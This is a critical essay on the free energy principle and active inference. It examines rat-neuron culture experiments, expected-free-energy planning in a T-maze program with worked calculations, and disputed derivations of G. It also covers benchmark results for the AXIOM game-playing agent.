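Now go back to the animal that smells food, and let x be its belief that food is present. Its free energy is

F = x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) − x ln[p(o, food)/p(o, no food)] − ln p(o, no food)

The last term doesn't depend on x, so the two expressions have the same slope if Wo + h equals the logarithm of the ratio in F. That ratio is 0.4/0.1 with a smell and 0.1/0.4 without one, so W must be 2.77 and h must be −1.39. The neuron then settles at 0.8 when there is a smell and 0.2 when there isn't, which are the exact Bayesian answers. Raising the prior for food from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.20 to h, so the neuron settles at 0.69 without a smell.

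Every choice of W and h matches infinitely many combinations of a prior and a pair of smell probabilities, just as the counter of heads and tails fitted many pairs of coins. The neuron's responses alone therefore can't refute the claim that it performs inference.

Learning adds a real constraint because Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston assume that changes in the connections lower the same cost as changes in activity do. This assumption produces a version of Hebbian learning, in which a connection strengthens when the cells it joins are active together, plus a term that keeps activity in balance. The parts of the network then correspond to parts of a Bayesian model.

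| In the network | In the Bayesian model |
|---|---|
| Activity | Belief about the present hidden causes |
| Connection strengths | Belief about how those causes produce inputs |
| Readiness to fire, after allowing for connection strengths | Prior probability of each cause |
| Chemical signal that modifies learning | Risk |

The last row applies to networks that act. A chemical signal, perhaps dopamine, arrives after the outcome of an action and multiplies the Hebbian change by 1 − 2Γ, where Γ is the risk. The connections behind the recent choice strengthen if Γ is below 0.5 and weaken if it is above 0.5.

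In a simulated maze, the network had to reach the right-hand edge. The modellers set the risk signal, Γ, to 0 if the network had recently moved far enough to the right, 0.45 if it had moved only a little to the right, and 0.55 if it hadn't moved right at all. The network moved at random at first but learned to reach the edge. It failed much more often if the signal wasn't delayed. Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston distinguish this scheme from standard reinforcement learning algorithms, but the risk signal serves the same function as a reward, and the modellers decided that moving right was good. *Transferring active inference to newly encountered prism-shifted environments* uses the same kind of network to simulate a person reaching for a target, with the distance from the target as the risk.

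The result is an equivalence, but it holds only once enough time has passed for some smaller terms to become negligible. What we can conclude from it about a brain depends on whether real neurons learn the way the network does.

### Rat neurons and two hidden signals

Isomura, Kotani and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental validation of the free-energy principle with in vitro neural networks*, tested the principle with rat neurons. They grew about half a million cortical cells over 64 electrodes and delivered pulses through 32 of them. Two hidden signals, each on or off at random, determined the pulses. Half of these 32 electrodes copied the first signal 75% of the time and the second 25% of the time, and the other half did the reverse. Separating the two signals is like telling apart two voices at a party when each ear hears a mixture.

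The cells received a new pattern every second for 256 seconds and then rested for about four minutes. The team repeated this session 100 times, which took about 14 hours. They counted the spikes between 10 and 30 milliseconds after each pulse, because most spikes that a pulse triggers directly come earlier.

Across 30 experiments on 21 untreated cultures, an average of 17 electrodes per experiment picked up responses favouring the first signal, 15 picked up responses favouring the second, and 11.5 showed no preference. These preferences grew stronger with training. A drug that blocks NMDA receptors, which many forms of learning depend on, reduced the effect.

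Isomura, Kotani and Jimbo reported the basic effect in 2015, in *Cultured Cortical Neurons Can Perform Blind Source Separation*. The 2023 paper takes most of its recordings of untreated cultures from that study. Isomura and Friston (2018), in *In vitro neural networks minimise variational free energy*, had already compared such responses with those of an ideal Bayesian observer. The 2023 paper adds an attempt to change the cultures' prior and a forecast of how they would learn.

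#### Shifting the prior with drugs

According to the equivalence result, a culture's excitability acts as its prior probability that a hidden signal is on. In the simulations, a network learned well with a prior of 0.5, which matched how often the signals were actually on, and poorly with a prior of 0.2 or 0.8.

Isomura and colleagues made some cultures less excitable with diazepam, which strengthens inhibition between neurons, and others more excitable with bicuculline, which blocks inhibition. In the new recordings, the average response was 2.3 spikes per pulse with diazepam (7 experiments), 3.0 without a drug (7) and 3.7 with bicuculline (6). The shifts were roughly 0.7 standard deviations with diazepam and 0.5 with bicuculline, so the groups overlapped considerably. Both drugs significantly reduced the cultures' ability to tell the signals apart, as the model predicted.

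Many other accounts would predict the same thing. Neurons probably learn best within a certain range of activity, so a drug that pushes them above or below it would impair learning. Experimenters could distinguish the two explanations by leaving the hidden signals on 80% of the time. If excitability is the prior, an untreated culture would then have the wrong prior and the right dose of bicuculline would correct it, so the drugged culture should learn better than the untreated one. If the drug simply interferes with learning, the drugged culture should still learn worse.

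#### Forecasting what the cultures would learn

The more impressive test used only the first 10 sessions to predict the other 90. Isomura and colleagues estimated each culture's prior and connection strengths from its early responses, then ran the model forward without giving it any of the later recordings.

They report an error of less than 4% for connection strengths up to the last session, and say the model predicted more than 80% of the responses in session 100. Since the model could have got the later sessions wrong, this is better evidence than a fit to all the data would have been. The prediction is a forecast only in a limited sense, because most of the recordings had existed for years.

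The 4% figure also needs a baseline. The team inferred the connection strengths from the responses, using the same model, rather than measuring them directly. After a standard rescaling, each inferred strength is the average value of one input, weighted by how active or how quiet a group of neurons was. If the group's activity were unrelated to the inputs, every strength would be 0.5. If the group tracked the first signal perfectly, the strengths would be 0.875 and 0.625 when it was active, and 0.125 and 0.375 when it was quiet. A culture that got only a third of the way from the first pattern to the second would differ from the first by just 3.4% on the paper's measure, so a forecast that missed most of the learning could still have a small error.

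Isomura and colleagues also report a strong correlation between predicted and estimated strengths, which a forecast of 0.5 everywhere could not produce. The best comparison would be with other learning rules, given the same 10 sessions. The model's rule is Hebbian learning with a balancing term, and a neuroscientist could write it down without knowing about free energy and make identical predictions.

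The review *Dissociated neuronal cultures as model systems for self-organized prediction* calls the experiment the most direct evidence yet that cultures perform variational Bayesian inference. That may well be true, but the experiment provides stronger support for a particular rule for how these neurons learn than for the interpretation of that rule as inference.

### What an experiment can test

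Isomura and colleagues accept that finding a Bayesian model that fits the neurons is not enough to validate the free energy principle, so they test whether a particular model predicts new data. Their paper's title still refers to validating the principle.

| Claim | A result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Some generative model describes the culture | None |
| Activity and learning lower the same cost | Connections change in ways that raise the cost |
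| Excitability is the prior for the signals being on | More excitable cultures still learn worse when the signals are usually on |

If the forecast had failed, the team could have kept the principle and changed the model. Isomura, Shimazaki and Friston point out, for example, that neurons with a different response curve would correspond to a different generative model. The forecast's success therefore can't confirm the principle, because its failure would not have counted against it. The success does support a specific and useful hypothesis about cortical cells in a dish.

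The results of the Pong experiment are open to reinterpretation. Human neurons at first played worse than chips with no cells, and Kagan and colleagues suggested that this might be poor control or perhaps exploration. Active inference allows for exploration, so both good and bad play could fit it unless the modeller says in advance how much exploring to expect.

### Whether an exact description is a true one

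Even if the model of the rat neurons keeps passing its tests, that would not settle whether the neurons really have priors and beliefs or whether these are only useful fictions. Scientific realists think that successful models are at least partly true of what they describe, while instrumentalists treat them as tools for prediction.

Robertson, Kiverstein and Kirchhoff defend realism about some free energy models. They accuse many instrumentalists of a "literalist fallacy", which is assuming that a realist must think organisms literally embody the mathematics, then rejecting realism because organisms don't. A realist can accept that a model simplifies and distorts but still think it gets something right. Robertson and colleagues argue that the success of active inference models of eye movements is some evidence that those models do.

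They are right that simplification doesn't make a model a fiction. A map of the London Underground distorts distances but correctly shows which stations are connected. But anyone who defends a model this way has to say which parts of it are true. In the rat experiment, the best candidates are the relations between excitability, connection strength and learning. The predictions would be the same if nobody called the excitability a prior, so their success alone gives little reason to think it literally is one.

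Kirchhoff seems to accept something close to this. Introducing his book *The Idealized Mind* (2025), he writes that the brain "does not literally compute" and that models of mental representation have no counterpart in reality, much as there are no ideal gases. He thinks this is compatible with realism, because an idealised model can still lead to approximately true descriptions.

In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston replies that an idealised description can still be exact. An astronomer can describe the Moon's movement exactly by treating it as a sphere with only a position and a velocity, although someone landing there needs to know about the craters. Similarly, he says, inference can be an exact description of neurons' activity at a suitable scale, such as that of large populations of cells. On this view, "as if" marks a mathematical equivalence that allows more than one interpretation.

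In his *Response to Karl Friston*, Kirchhoff agrees that there is an exact description but says it belongs to an idealised model. The Moon moves exactly like a featureless sphere only in a theoretical vacuum. He compares the free energy principle to Galileo's claim that a ball released on one side of a U-shaped track will rise to the same height on the other side. This is exactly true without friction or air resistance, but no real ball does this. The comparison places the principle among respected scientific idealisations, so Kirchhoff doesn't mean it as a criticism.

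Kirchhoff's argument is stronger. Even the Moon moves slightly differently from a perfect sphere, and astronomers who measure its distance with lasers have to allow for its shape. Similarly, in the rat experiment, the network's cost is mathematically equivalent to free energy, but the network only approximates the tissue. Isomura and colleagues averaged the responses of many electrodes, removed the overall trend and rescaled the results to lie between 0 and 1 before comparing them with the model, and the model still made errors.

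Friston could reply that a better choice of scale would remove the errors. That is possible, but it would have to be shown for each kind of tissue. Friston himself says that even an exact match would leave several interpretations open, so it would not establish that the neurons hold beliefs in any stronger sense than bead s does.

### Whether the cultures are agents

On the descriptive reading, an observer can model both kinds of culture as minimising free energy. This description is better supported for the rat cultures, because the model's predictions about them could have failed. But the rat cultures are poor candidates for agency. Even the looser definition in *Active Inference* requires an agent to sample its surroundings, and these cells could not, because they received the same pulses whatever they did. The Pong cultures could sample theirs, since moving the paddle changed what they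 received next. Nobody has shown that they chose among plans, which the stricter definition requires.

In the Pong experiment, the prescriptive reading applies mainly to what the experimenters did. Kagan and colleagues describe the cultures' behaviour as "externally defined" and goal-directed. They decided which activity would move the paddle and what would follow a miss. The cells needed nutrients to survive, but hitting the ball didn't provide any. A culture that played badly therefore failed by the experimenters' standard, whereas a starving bacterium fails to maintain itself.

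Kagan and colleagues used free energy as a guide to design, taking from it the idea of training the cells with unpredictable stimulation. The idea seems to have worked, whether or not the explanation for it is right, but so far it is a rule for teaching neurons rather than for building an agent.

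## A maze program built to minimise expected free energy

Observers supplied the generative models for the bacterium and the neurons. A programmer can instead write a generative model into a computer program, which then calculates free energy explicitly. The standard example in active inference is a program that looks for food in a T-shaped maze. The food is in the left or right arm, and a cue elsewhere in the maze shows which. The program can guess an arm, or take the time to check the cue first.

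### The model and the cycle

Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) describe the usual method in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*. The programmer writes the generative model and the preferences as tables of numbers.

| Table | Contents | In the maze |
|---|---|---|
| A | The probability of each observation in each hidden state | At the cue, an arrow points towards the food |
| B | The probability of each next state, given the present state and an action | Moving changes the program's location but not the food's |
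| C | The preference model | Food is better than nothing, and nothing is better than a shock |
| D | The belief about the first state | The food is equally likely to be on either side |

The program then repeats a cycle. It receives an observation and infers the hidden state by adjusting its belief to lower F, which depends on the observations it has already received. It scores each plan by its expected free energy, G, which depends on the observations it predicts, and gives the plan a probability proportional to e^−G. Then it takes an action.

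Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, use a maze with five locations. The program can try to move in four directions and plans four moves ahead, which gives 256 possible plans. Planning twenty moves ahead would give about a trillion. To limit this growth, Da Costa and colleagues suggest dropping a plan once its score is much worse than the best plan's, but they concede that this won't be enough for very long plans.

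### Two forms of expected free energy

The first form of G adds risk to ambiguity. Write π for a plan, s for the hidden state, o for an observation and p̃ for the preference model. Then

G(π) = D[ q(s|π) ‖ p̃(s) ] + E[ H(o|s) ]

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and E is an average over what the program predicts. Risk is the divergence between the states the program predicts and the states it prefers. Ambiguity is the average entropy H of the observations in each state, meaning how uncertain they would be even if the program knew the state. Switching on a light in a dark room reduces ambiguity.

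The second form is

G(π) = −E[ ln p̃(o) ] − E[ D[ q(s|o,π) ‖ q(s|π) ] ]

The first term is the average surprisal of the predicted outcomes under the preference model. The second subtracts the expected information gain, which is the predicted average shift in the program's belief after the next observation.

### Looking at the cue

Suppose the program's preferences are 0.7 for food, 0.2 for nothing and 0.1 for a shock, which it gets if it enters the wrong arm. It has no preference about which way the arrow points. Doors block both arms on the first move, so the program can only look at the cue or wait.

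Either way it gets nothing, which has a surprisal of −ln 0.2 = 1.609. Looking also moves its belief about the food from 0.5 to certainty, an information gain of ln 2 = 0.693. So

G(look) = 1.609 − 0.693 = 0.916

G(wait) = 1.609 − 0 = 1.609

Since e^−0.916 is 0.4 and e^−1.609 is 0.2, the program looks with probability 2/3. Programmers can make its choice less random by multiplying G by a constant, and a constant of 4 raises the probability to 94%. Da Costa and colleagues' basic version takes the most probable action, so it would always look.

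The program is less likely to look at a less reliable cue. If the arrow is right only 80% of the time, the expected information gain falls to 0.193 nats and G rises to 1.416, so the program looks with probability 0.55. The 0.5 nats of lost information gain are the arrow's ambiguity in the first form of G.

If the reliable arrow has pointed left and the doors have opened, going left scores 0.357, waiting scores 1.609 and going right scores 2.303. Converting these scores into probabilities gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the same numbers as the preferences. A program that draws its actions at random from these probabilities will walk into the shock one time in ten, even though its belief about the food is certain and correct.

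### Two steps ahead

The information term determines the first move only because the program looks one step ahead. If it looks two steps ahead, it can compare following the arrow with waiting and then guessing.

| Strategy | Preference term | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then go where the arrow points | 1.97 | 0.69 | 1.27 |
| Wait, then guess an arm | 2.94 | 0.69 | 2.25 |

The preference term already favours the cue. The information term does not affect the comparison, because a guess also reveals where the food is, though the program may receive a shock in the process.

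This assumes that the program can plan to respond to the arrow. Nuijten and colleagues distinguish a plan, a fixed sequence of actions, from a policy, which chooses each action according to the program's current state. "Look, then go left" is a plan that ignores the arrow, and its preference term is 2.94, no better than waiting and guessing.

For fixed plans, then, the information term has to break the tie, and in this example it does so by counting the same discovery twice. In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?* (2020), Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley point out that the standard calculation treats time steps as independent, so a program using it credits "look, then go left" with 0.693 nats at the cue and another 0.693 in the arm, although there is only one fact to learn. This lowers G to 1.55, compared with 2.25 for waiting and guessing.

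Nuijten and colleagues ran their maze program 200 times with the information terms and 200 times with each of two scores that lacked them. With the terms, the program visited the cue and found the reward every time, but without them it never visited the cue, and it found the reward about half the time. However, the actions it planned could depend only on its location, not on what it would see at the cue. The test shows that a program with this limitation needs the information terms. A program that can plan to follow the cue would visit it even without those terms, because doing so would help it get the reward.

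In their second maze, the program's movements were partly random. With standard planning, which uses G to score fixed plans, the program visited the cue in only 66% of runs. With their own version, which lets actions depend on location, it visited the cue in every run. In a third task, the program had to find a key and unlock a door. The information terms made no difference to how often it succeeded, because it came across the key and the door while moving around.

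With one move left, the program would still look at the cue rather than wait, although it can no longer use what it learns. In ordinary decision theory, information is valuable if it could improve a later choice. G also assigns value to information for its own sake, which might suit an explorer but is odd on a last move.

### When the two forms disagree

The two forms of G are equal if risk compares predicted and preferred outcomes. But the first form, as written above, compares states, and *System-level nonequivalence between integrated information and expected free energy* (2026) warns against assuming that the versions are interchangeable.

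In the maze, for example, if the programmer expresses preferences about states and makes the cue's location exactly as desirable as the starting point, looking and waiting have the same risk. Neither has any ambiguity, because the food's location fully determines the arrow, and the view from the starting point never changes. G is therefore the same for both, so minimising it does not favour looking over waiting.

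Nuijten and colleagues avoid this by subtracting a third term, novelty, which rewards information about the model's parameters. They treat the food's location as a parameter, so learning it lowers G. This repair is sensible, but it means that whether the program seeks information about the food depends on whether its programmer classed the food's location as a state or a parameter.

### Whether G is free energy extended into the future

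Millidge and colleagues reconstruct the usual argument for G as follows. According to the free energy principle, everything about an organism changes to minimise free energy, including whatever determines its plans. An organism that expected to choose plans with high free energy would contradict this, so it must expect to choose plans that minimise free energy in the future. It doesn't know its future observations, so it has to use an expected value, which proponents of the argument take to be G.

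They object to the last step. If we keep the formula for F and average it over predicted observations, we get what they call the free energy of the future:

E[ ln q(s|o) − ln p̃(o,s) ]

whereas G is

E[ ln q(s|π) − ln p̃(o,s) ]

The free energy of the future uses the belief the program would have after the observation, as F does, while G uses its belief beforehand. Subtracting one from the other shows that G is the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is in G "by construction" and does not come from extending F.

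G also lacks the property that made F useful, which is that F is an upper bound on surprisal. The free energy of the future is an upper bound on expected surprisal, but G usually lies below expected surprisal. When the program looks at the cue, its expected surprisal is 1.609 and G is 0.916. Looking lowers G, but the outcome is exactly as surprising as if the program had waited.

Millidge and colleagues add that an agent minimising the free energy of the future would avoid exploring. This result depends on p̃(o,s), which combines preferences with a model of how outcomes relate to hidden states. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, describe active inference as minimising how far beliefs and plans deviate from given reference models. Someone has to build these reference models, and can do so in more than one way.

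One way multiplies the preference for each outcome by the belief the program would hold after that outcome. Another multiplies the preference for each outcome in a given state by the program's prior belief about that state. If the preference for "nothing" in the second way stays at 0.2 wherever the food is, waiting scores 1.609 in every case and looking scores as follows.

| How the programmer builds p̃(o,s) | Free energy of the future | G |
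|---|---|---|
| p̃(o) q(s\|o) | 1.609 | 0.916 |
| p̃(o\|s) q(s\|π) | 2.303 | 1.609 |

Only one of the four scores makes the program prefer looking at the cue to waiting. Two make it indifferent, and one makes it avoid the cue. So Millidge and colleagues are right that curiosity doesn't follow from extending F into the future, but their stronger claim, that the extension discourages curiosity, holds only for some ways of combining the model and the preferences.

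They propose a third score, the free energy of the expected future, which measures the divergence between the program's predicted and preferred futures. It reduces to F once the observation arrives, so a program could use one score for both perception and planning. They suggest this could be an argument that the free energy principle requires the score.

With p̃(o,s) built in the first way, this score also gives 0.916 for looking at the reliable arrow, but it gives the same value for looking at an arrow that points left or right at random. Millidge and colleagues acknowledge that their score favours situations in which observations are hard to predict, as they are with a random arrow. More sensibly, G gives the random arrow the same value as waiting, 1.609. The score with the closer connection to F is therefore worse at distinguishing a useful cue from noise. Millidge and colleagues say that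 their results don't count against using G, and they encourage people to experiment with different objectives.

### Deriving G from a steady state

Da Costa and colleagues take a different route. They treat an agent's preferences as the steady state that it is guaranteed to reach given enough time, then ask how it must choose its plans. They obtain a family of scores,

risk + β × ambiguity

where β can be zero or any positive number. Setting β to 0 gives an existing method called KL control, which only tries to make the predicted states match the preferred ones. Setting it to 1 gives G.

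The steady state alone doesn't fix β at 1. To justify that value, Da Costa and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that systems with a steady state and a Markov blanket are most likely to follow paths that minimise G. That work belongs to the same body of physics that Biehl, Aguilera and their colleagues criticised, so it is weak support for the choice.

The proof also doesn't fully justify the rule the program uses. It shows that, on average at the steady state, a plan's score equals the negative log of its probability. The rule needs this to hold for each plan, up to a constant shared by all plans. Suppose a program chooses equally often between a plan that scores 0.2 and one that scores 1.186. The average score is 0.693, which equals −ln 0.5, as the proof requires. But the rule would choose the first plan 73% of the time.

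Even a complete proof would not cover the maze program, because the program's preferences do not describe a steady state that it settles into. A programmer set them at 0.7 for food, 0.2 for nothing and 0.1 for a shock. If the program always looks at the cue and then takes the food, half of its outcomes are food, half are nothing, and none are shocks.

*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) traces the form of G to the version of the free energy principle that deals with whole paths through time, and describes planning as the result of "placing priors over paths" so that they minimise expected free energy. A derivation from paths might avoid the problems with steady states. But it would be a descriptive claim about how systems of a certain kind are likely to behave, and a programmer who puts such a prior in a maze program is still choosing to do so.

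### Adding priors until F gives G

De Vries and colleagues found another way to connect the two quantities in a 2025 preprint, which Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries developed into their 2026 paper. They keep the formula for F but add extra factors, which they call epistemic priors, to the generative model. These factors make some possibilities more probable because of what the program would learn from them.

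In the one-step choice, looking and waiting both have a weight of 0.2 when the model contains only the preferences, so each has a probability of 1/2. Each weight is then multiplied by the exponential of the expected information gain, which is e^0.693 = 2 for looking and e^0 = 1 for waiting. The weights become 0.4 and 0.2, and the program looks with probability 2/3, as it did when it used G.

The full construction has three epistemic priors.

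| The prior favours | Its role in recovering G |
|---|---|
| Plans that leave many future states open | Completes the risk term |
| States in which observations are predictable | Supplies the ambiguity term |
| Observations that reveal the model's parameters | Supplies the novelty term |

Nuijten and colleagues prove that, with these priors, F equals the expected value of G plus a constant and a complexity term, which measures how far the program's beliefs about the future move from its original model. Minimising F therefore gives nearly the same result as minimising G, but not always exactly the same. This is why *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) describes the original result as minimising a bound on G.

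This is a valid derivation of G from F, given the priors. Nuijten and colleagues acknowledge that the priors do not encode intuitive preferences but "are constructed so that" F splits into these terms.

The same method works for any other score S. If a programmer gives each plan a prior proportional to e^−S, F will equal the expected value of S plus complexity and a constant. To make a program that avoids information, the programmer could change the factor for looking from 2 to 1/2. The weights would become 0.1 and 0.2, and the program would look with probability 1/3. The curious program and the incurious one both minimise F perfectly. They behave differently because of the prior, so adding it is a design choice.

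The epistemic priors also differ from ordinary priors, which represent what someone believes before seeing the evidence. Epistemic priors depend on the belief q that the program is trying to calculate, so it has to find a belief and a set of priors that fit each other. Nuijten and colleagues report that their optimisation settled reliably in every environment they tried, so this dependence seems manageable in practice.

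In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026), Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues prove that the free energy of the enlarged model equals that of the original model plus explicit entropy corrections. A programmer can therefore describe the same program as having either an unusual model or an unusual objective. That makes it harder to argue that the priors leave plain free energy minimisation intact.

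They also show that proper planning needs a further correction, because ordinary inference can be too optimistic. Suppose the maze has a slippery floor that sometimes carries the program left and sometimes right. If the program assumes that it will reach the food and then infers how it will get there, it may conclude that the floor will slide it towards the food. A planner has to treat the direction of the slide as outside its control.

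*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) extends the approach to programs that learn several parts of their model at once, again by changing the model and keeping the objective. It adds an epistemic prior for each factor that the model lacks, plus the planning correction. Engineers can then reuse existing approximation methods for F, which is a good reason to use the priors whether or not the free energy principle is true.

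### What active inference adds to the principle

To get from the free energy principle to the maze program, someone has to make several further choices.

| What the maze program uses | What a programmer could have used |
|---|---|
| A model of future states and observations | A model of the present only, as in the governor |
| Preferences that someone wrote down | The frequencies of the program's actual outcomes |
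| G as the score for plans | Risk alone, or the free energy of the expected future |
| Probabilities proportional to e^−G | Always taking the plan with the lowest score |

Da Costa and colleagues draw part of this distinction. They separate active inference as a principle, which they think follows from basic assumptions about living systems, from active inference as a process theory, which is a hypothesis about how brains might carry it out. They count the minimisation of G as part of the principle, but the disputes over its derivation suggest that it should be treated as a hypothesis, at least for now.

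*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (Kenny, 2026) separates active inference from the free energy principle altogether. Kenny argues that the principle is too general to specify a precise objective for action. In his version, a program treats future states and observations as hidden variables, just like past states, and infers all of them by minimising a single divergence from its model. For perception this divergence is the same as F, and for action it differs from one kind of expected free energy by an entropy term. He can therefore define an agent that perceives and acts by inference without using the principle or G.

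Leventov earlier treated active inference as a theory of agency based on statistical mechanics, but later came to see it as inspired by the free energy principle, not derived from it. That later view fits the maze program well. The principle gave people the idea that perception and action might share one mathematical form, and they then designed a score for plans that resembles F and encourages useful exploration. A future derivation from paths could still show that some living things behave as if they minimise G. In de Vries's engineering account, active inference is a "full commitment" to minimising F in physical agents. An engineer can make that commitment without such a derivation, but then has to justify it by its results.

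### Whether the program is an agent

On the descriptive reading, the maze program is a much clearer case than the rat neurons. Its probabilities are stored in the computer's memory and the code uses them to calculate F and G, so nobody has to interpret its physical states as beliefs. The mechanism claim is true of the program because the programmer wrote it to work that way. The program also meets both definitions of an agent in *Active Inference*, since it samples its surroundings and chooses among plans.

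The free energy principle has little to do with the maze program. The principle concerns systems that stay distinct from their surroundings, whereas a run of the program ends after a few moves, and the computer would last just as long if the program moved at random. An observer also couldn't tell from behaviour alone that the program minimises expected free energy, because a conventional planner whose only goal is food, and which can plan to follow the arrow, would make the same trip to the cue.

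The prescriptive reading fits the program easily, because its programmer intended it to minimise G and can check whether it does. If a typing error reversed the sign of the information term, the program would avoid the cue, and the programmer could rightly call that a fault. But G measures only how well the program satisfies the preferences in table C. If the programmer swapped the values for food and shock, the program would look at the cue and go to the shock, and G would be as low as before.

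Whether engineers should build agents this way depends partly on how well such programs perform compared with those built by other methods. Unlike a bacterium looking for food, the program has nothing at stake in the maze, since the computer can start another run as soon as one ends.

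## Game players and robots: the argument for building agents this way

A programmer had already filled in the maze program's tables, so it did not have to learn what a maze was. Engineers usually write active inference programs this way, for one small task at a time. *AXIOM* (Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues, 2025) describes a program of the same name that builds its own model of a video game from the picture on the screen. The paper compares the program's learning speed with that of two programs that use other methods. The results bear directly on the design claim, that engineers who want an agent should build it to minimise free energy.

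### How AXIOM learns a game

AXIOM receives each picture as 33,600 coloured pixels and represents them as a small number of moving objects. Its generative model consists of four mixture models, which treat data as coming from several overlapping clusters.

| Part of the model | What it sorts | Example in a bat-and-ball game |
|---|---|---|
| Slot | Pixels into objects | These white pixels are one ball |
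| Identity | Objects into types, by colour and shape | This object is another brick |
| Transition | Movements into simple linear patterns | The ball is moving down and to the left |
| Recurrent | Situations into kinds, with the movement and reward that follow | A ball this close to the bat will bounce |

After each picture, the program lowers F by adjusting its beliefs about the objects and the model's parameters. Unlike many deep learning programs, it doesn't keep old pictures to train on again.

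The model grows as the game goes on. When a new observation arrives, the program compares the probability density that its best existing cluster gives the observation with α times the density that an empty cluster gives it, where α is a constant. If α is 0.1 and the empty cluster gives a density of 0.02, the program uses the existing cluster if its density is at least 0.002, and otherwise starts a new one. With a smaller α, the program adds clusters less readily.

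Every 500 pictures, the program also tries merging clusters in the recurrent part. It keeps mergers that lower the expected free energy of its predictions about movement and reward. For example, it may have lost points when the ball hit the bottom of the screen in several places. Merging those events lets it predict a loss anywhere along the bottom.

To choose an action, AXIOM simulates 512 sequences of 32 actions, three times each. It scores each sequence by its predicted reward plus a tenth of a point for every nat of expected information gain. It takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. The score is related to G, but it uses the game's points instead of a preference model, and the engineers choose the weight given to information.

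### How well it played

Heins and colleagues made ten games with the help of a large language model. Several resemble arcade classics such as Pong and Breakout. The objects are plain shapes in single colours, and the player gains a point for a success and loses one for a failure. Each program had 10,000 steps to learn each game, and the team repeated this ten times.

AXIOM was tested against two deep reinforcement learning programs known for learning from little data. BBF learns which actions are valuable without modelling the game, while DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and uses it to improve its play. The table gives the average total reward for each program and for two versions of AXIOM with a part removed.

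| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 | AXIOM without information gain | AXIOM without merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate (fly between pipes) | −90 | −90 | −114 | −71 | −87 |
| Bounce (Pong) | 27 | −1 | 14 | 8 | 8 |
| Cross (cross a busy road) | −68 | −48 | −27 | −7 | −34 |
| Drive (avoid other cars) | −49 | −37 | −45 | −32 | −67 |
| Explode (catch bombs) | 180 | 101 | 35 | 190 | 165 |
| Fruits (catch fruit, avoid rocks) | 182 | 86 | 60 | 200 | 141 |
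| Gold (collect coins, avoid dogs) | 190 | −26 | −21 | 207 | 45 |
| Hunt (collect items, avoid obstacles) | 206 | 4 | 6 | 216 | 48 |
| Impact (Breakout) | 189 | 122 | 168 | 181 | 197 |
| Jump (jump over obstacles) | −55 | −96 | −55 | −43 | −45 |

The full version of AXIOM beat both rivals in six games. Its lead was large compared with the variation between runs in Explode, Fruits, Gold and Hunt, but much less certain in Bounce and Impact. It tied with the better rival in Aviate and Jump. Heins and colleagues' own figures show it behind both rivals in Cross and Drive, although they write that it did at least as well as both in every game.

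After 100,000 steps at Hunt, BBF had caught up with the score AXIOM reached in 10,000, while DreamerV3 had made no measurable progress. In Gold, both rivals improved but levelled off below AXIOM. AXIOM has at most 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.5 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. It took 18 milliseconds to learn from each step, compared with 135 for BBF, but it also spent 252 to 534 milliseconds planning, which BBF doesn't do.

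AXIOM learned several of these games from far less experience than its rivals. It's hard to say how much of this is due to free energy, because AXIOM differs from them in many ways. It starts by assuming that the world consists of objects that move in simple ways and affect each other when they are close. The same team wrote the games, which consist of exactly these kinds of objects. Heins and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they engineered these assumptions by hand.

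They also mention reinforcement learning programs that represent objects, such as OC-STORM, but don't include one in their comparison. Comparing against a reinforcement learner with the same assumptions about objects would better test the objective itself. The paper's contact addresses belong to VERSES, an AI company that hosts the code and has a commercial interest in active inference. Results should therefore count for more when outsiders design the games and run the tests.

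### Taking out the curiosity

Expected free energy differs from ordinary reward-seeking mainly in its information term. When Heins and colleagues removed that term, AXIOM's average reward rose in eight of the ten games and fell in Bounce and Impact. Most of the gains were modest compared with the variation between runs, but those in Cross and Drive were large.

According to the AXIOM paper, collisions are among the most informative events early in a game, so a program that values information seeks them out several times. Without the information term, AXIOM hit a few cars in Cross and then stopped trying to cross the road. This version scored −7, better than any other version or rival, without learning to play.

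That makes total reward a poor measure of learning in Cross, and 10,000 steps may be too few for the gains from exploration to outweigh the reward lost while exploring. Heins and colleagues expect the information term to matter more in games where rewards are hard to find. They may be right, since the maze program with fixed plans needed it. But in these games the term hurt performance more often than it helped, although proponents present it as a main advantage of active inference.

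Merging clusters mattered much more. Without it, the average reward fell from 190 to 45 in Gold and from 206 to 48 in Hunt, where the player moves freely around the screen and has to apply what it learns in one place to another. But in Cross, merging interfered with curiosity. It put all the safe upward moves into one familiar cluster, so collisions became the more interesting events. When the program kept a separate cluster for each position, the far side of the road was still unfamiliar, so the program went there. The events such a program seeks out therefore depend on how its model groups them.

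The team also tried giving AXIOM in advance the distance within which two objects affect each other. This raised the average in nine of the ten games, though the distance had to be tuned for each game. These comparisons are good evidence that a Bayesian model with suitable assumptions can learn quickly, but they give little support to minimising expected free energy in particular.

### From nature to design

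Engineers had a reason to try this approach long before AXIOM produced any scores. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* (2022), Friston, Ramstead and colleagues argue that AI research should begin with what intelligence must be, given the physics of things that persist. All of them list VERSES as an affiliation.

They reason that a thing keeps a stable boundary in a changing world only if it can predict and control what happens there. Doing this amounts to gathering evidence for a model of its surroundings. They call this process self-evidencing and define intelligence as the capacity for it. They conclude that the next generation of AI systems "must be equipped with explicit beliefs about the state of the world".

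Friston and colleagues say that their account applies at any scale, "from rocks to rockstars", and that the inside of a rock "knows" its surroundings are below the melting point of rock. But a rock has no explicit beliefs, so explicit beliefs can't follow from the account alone.

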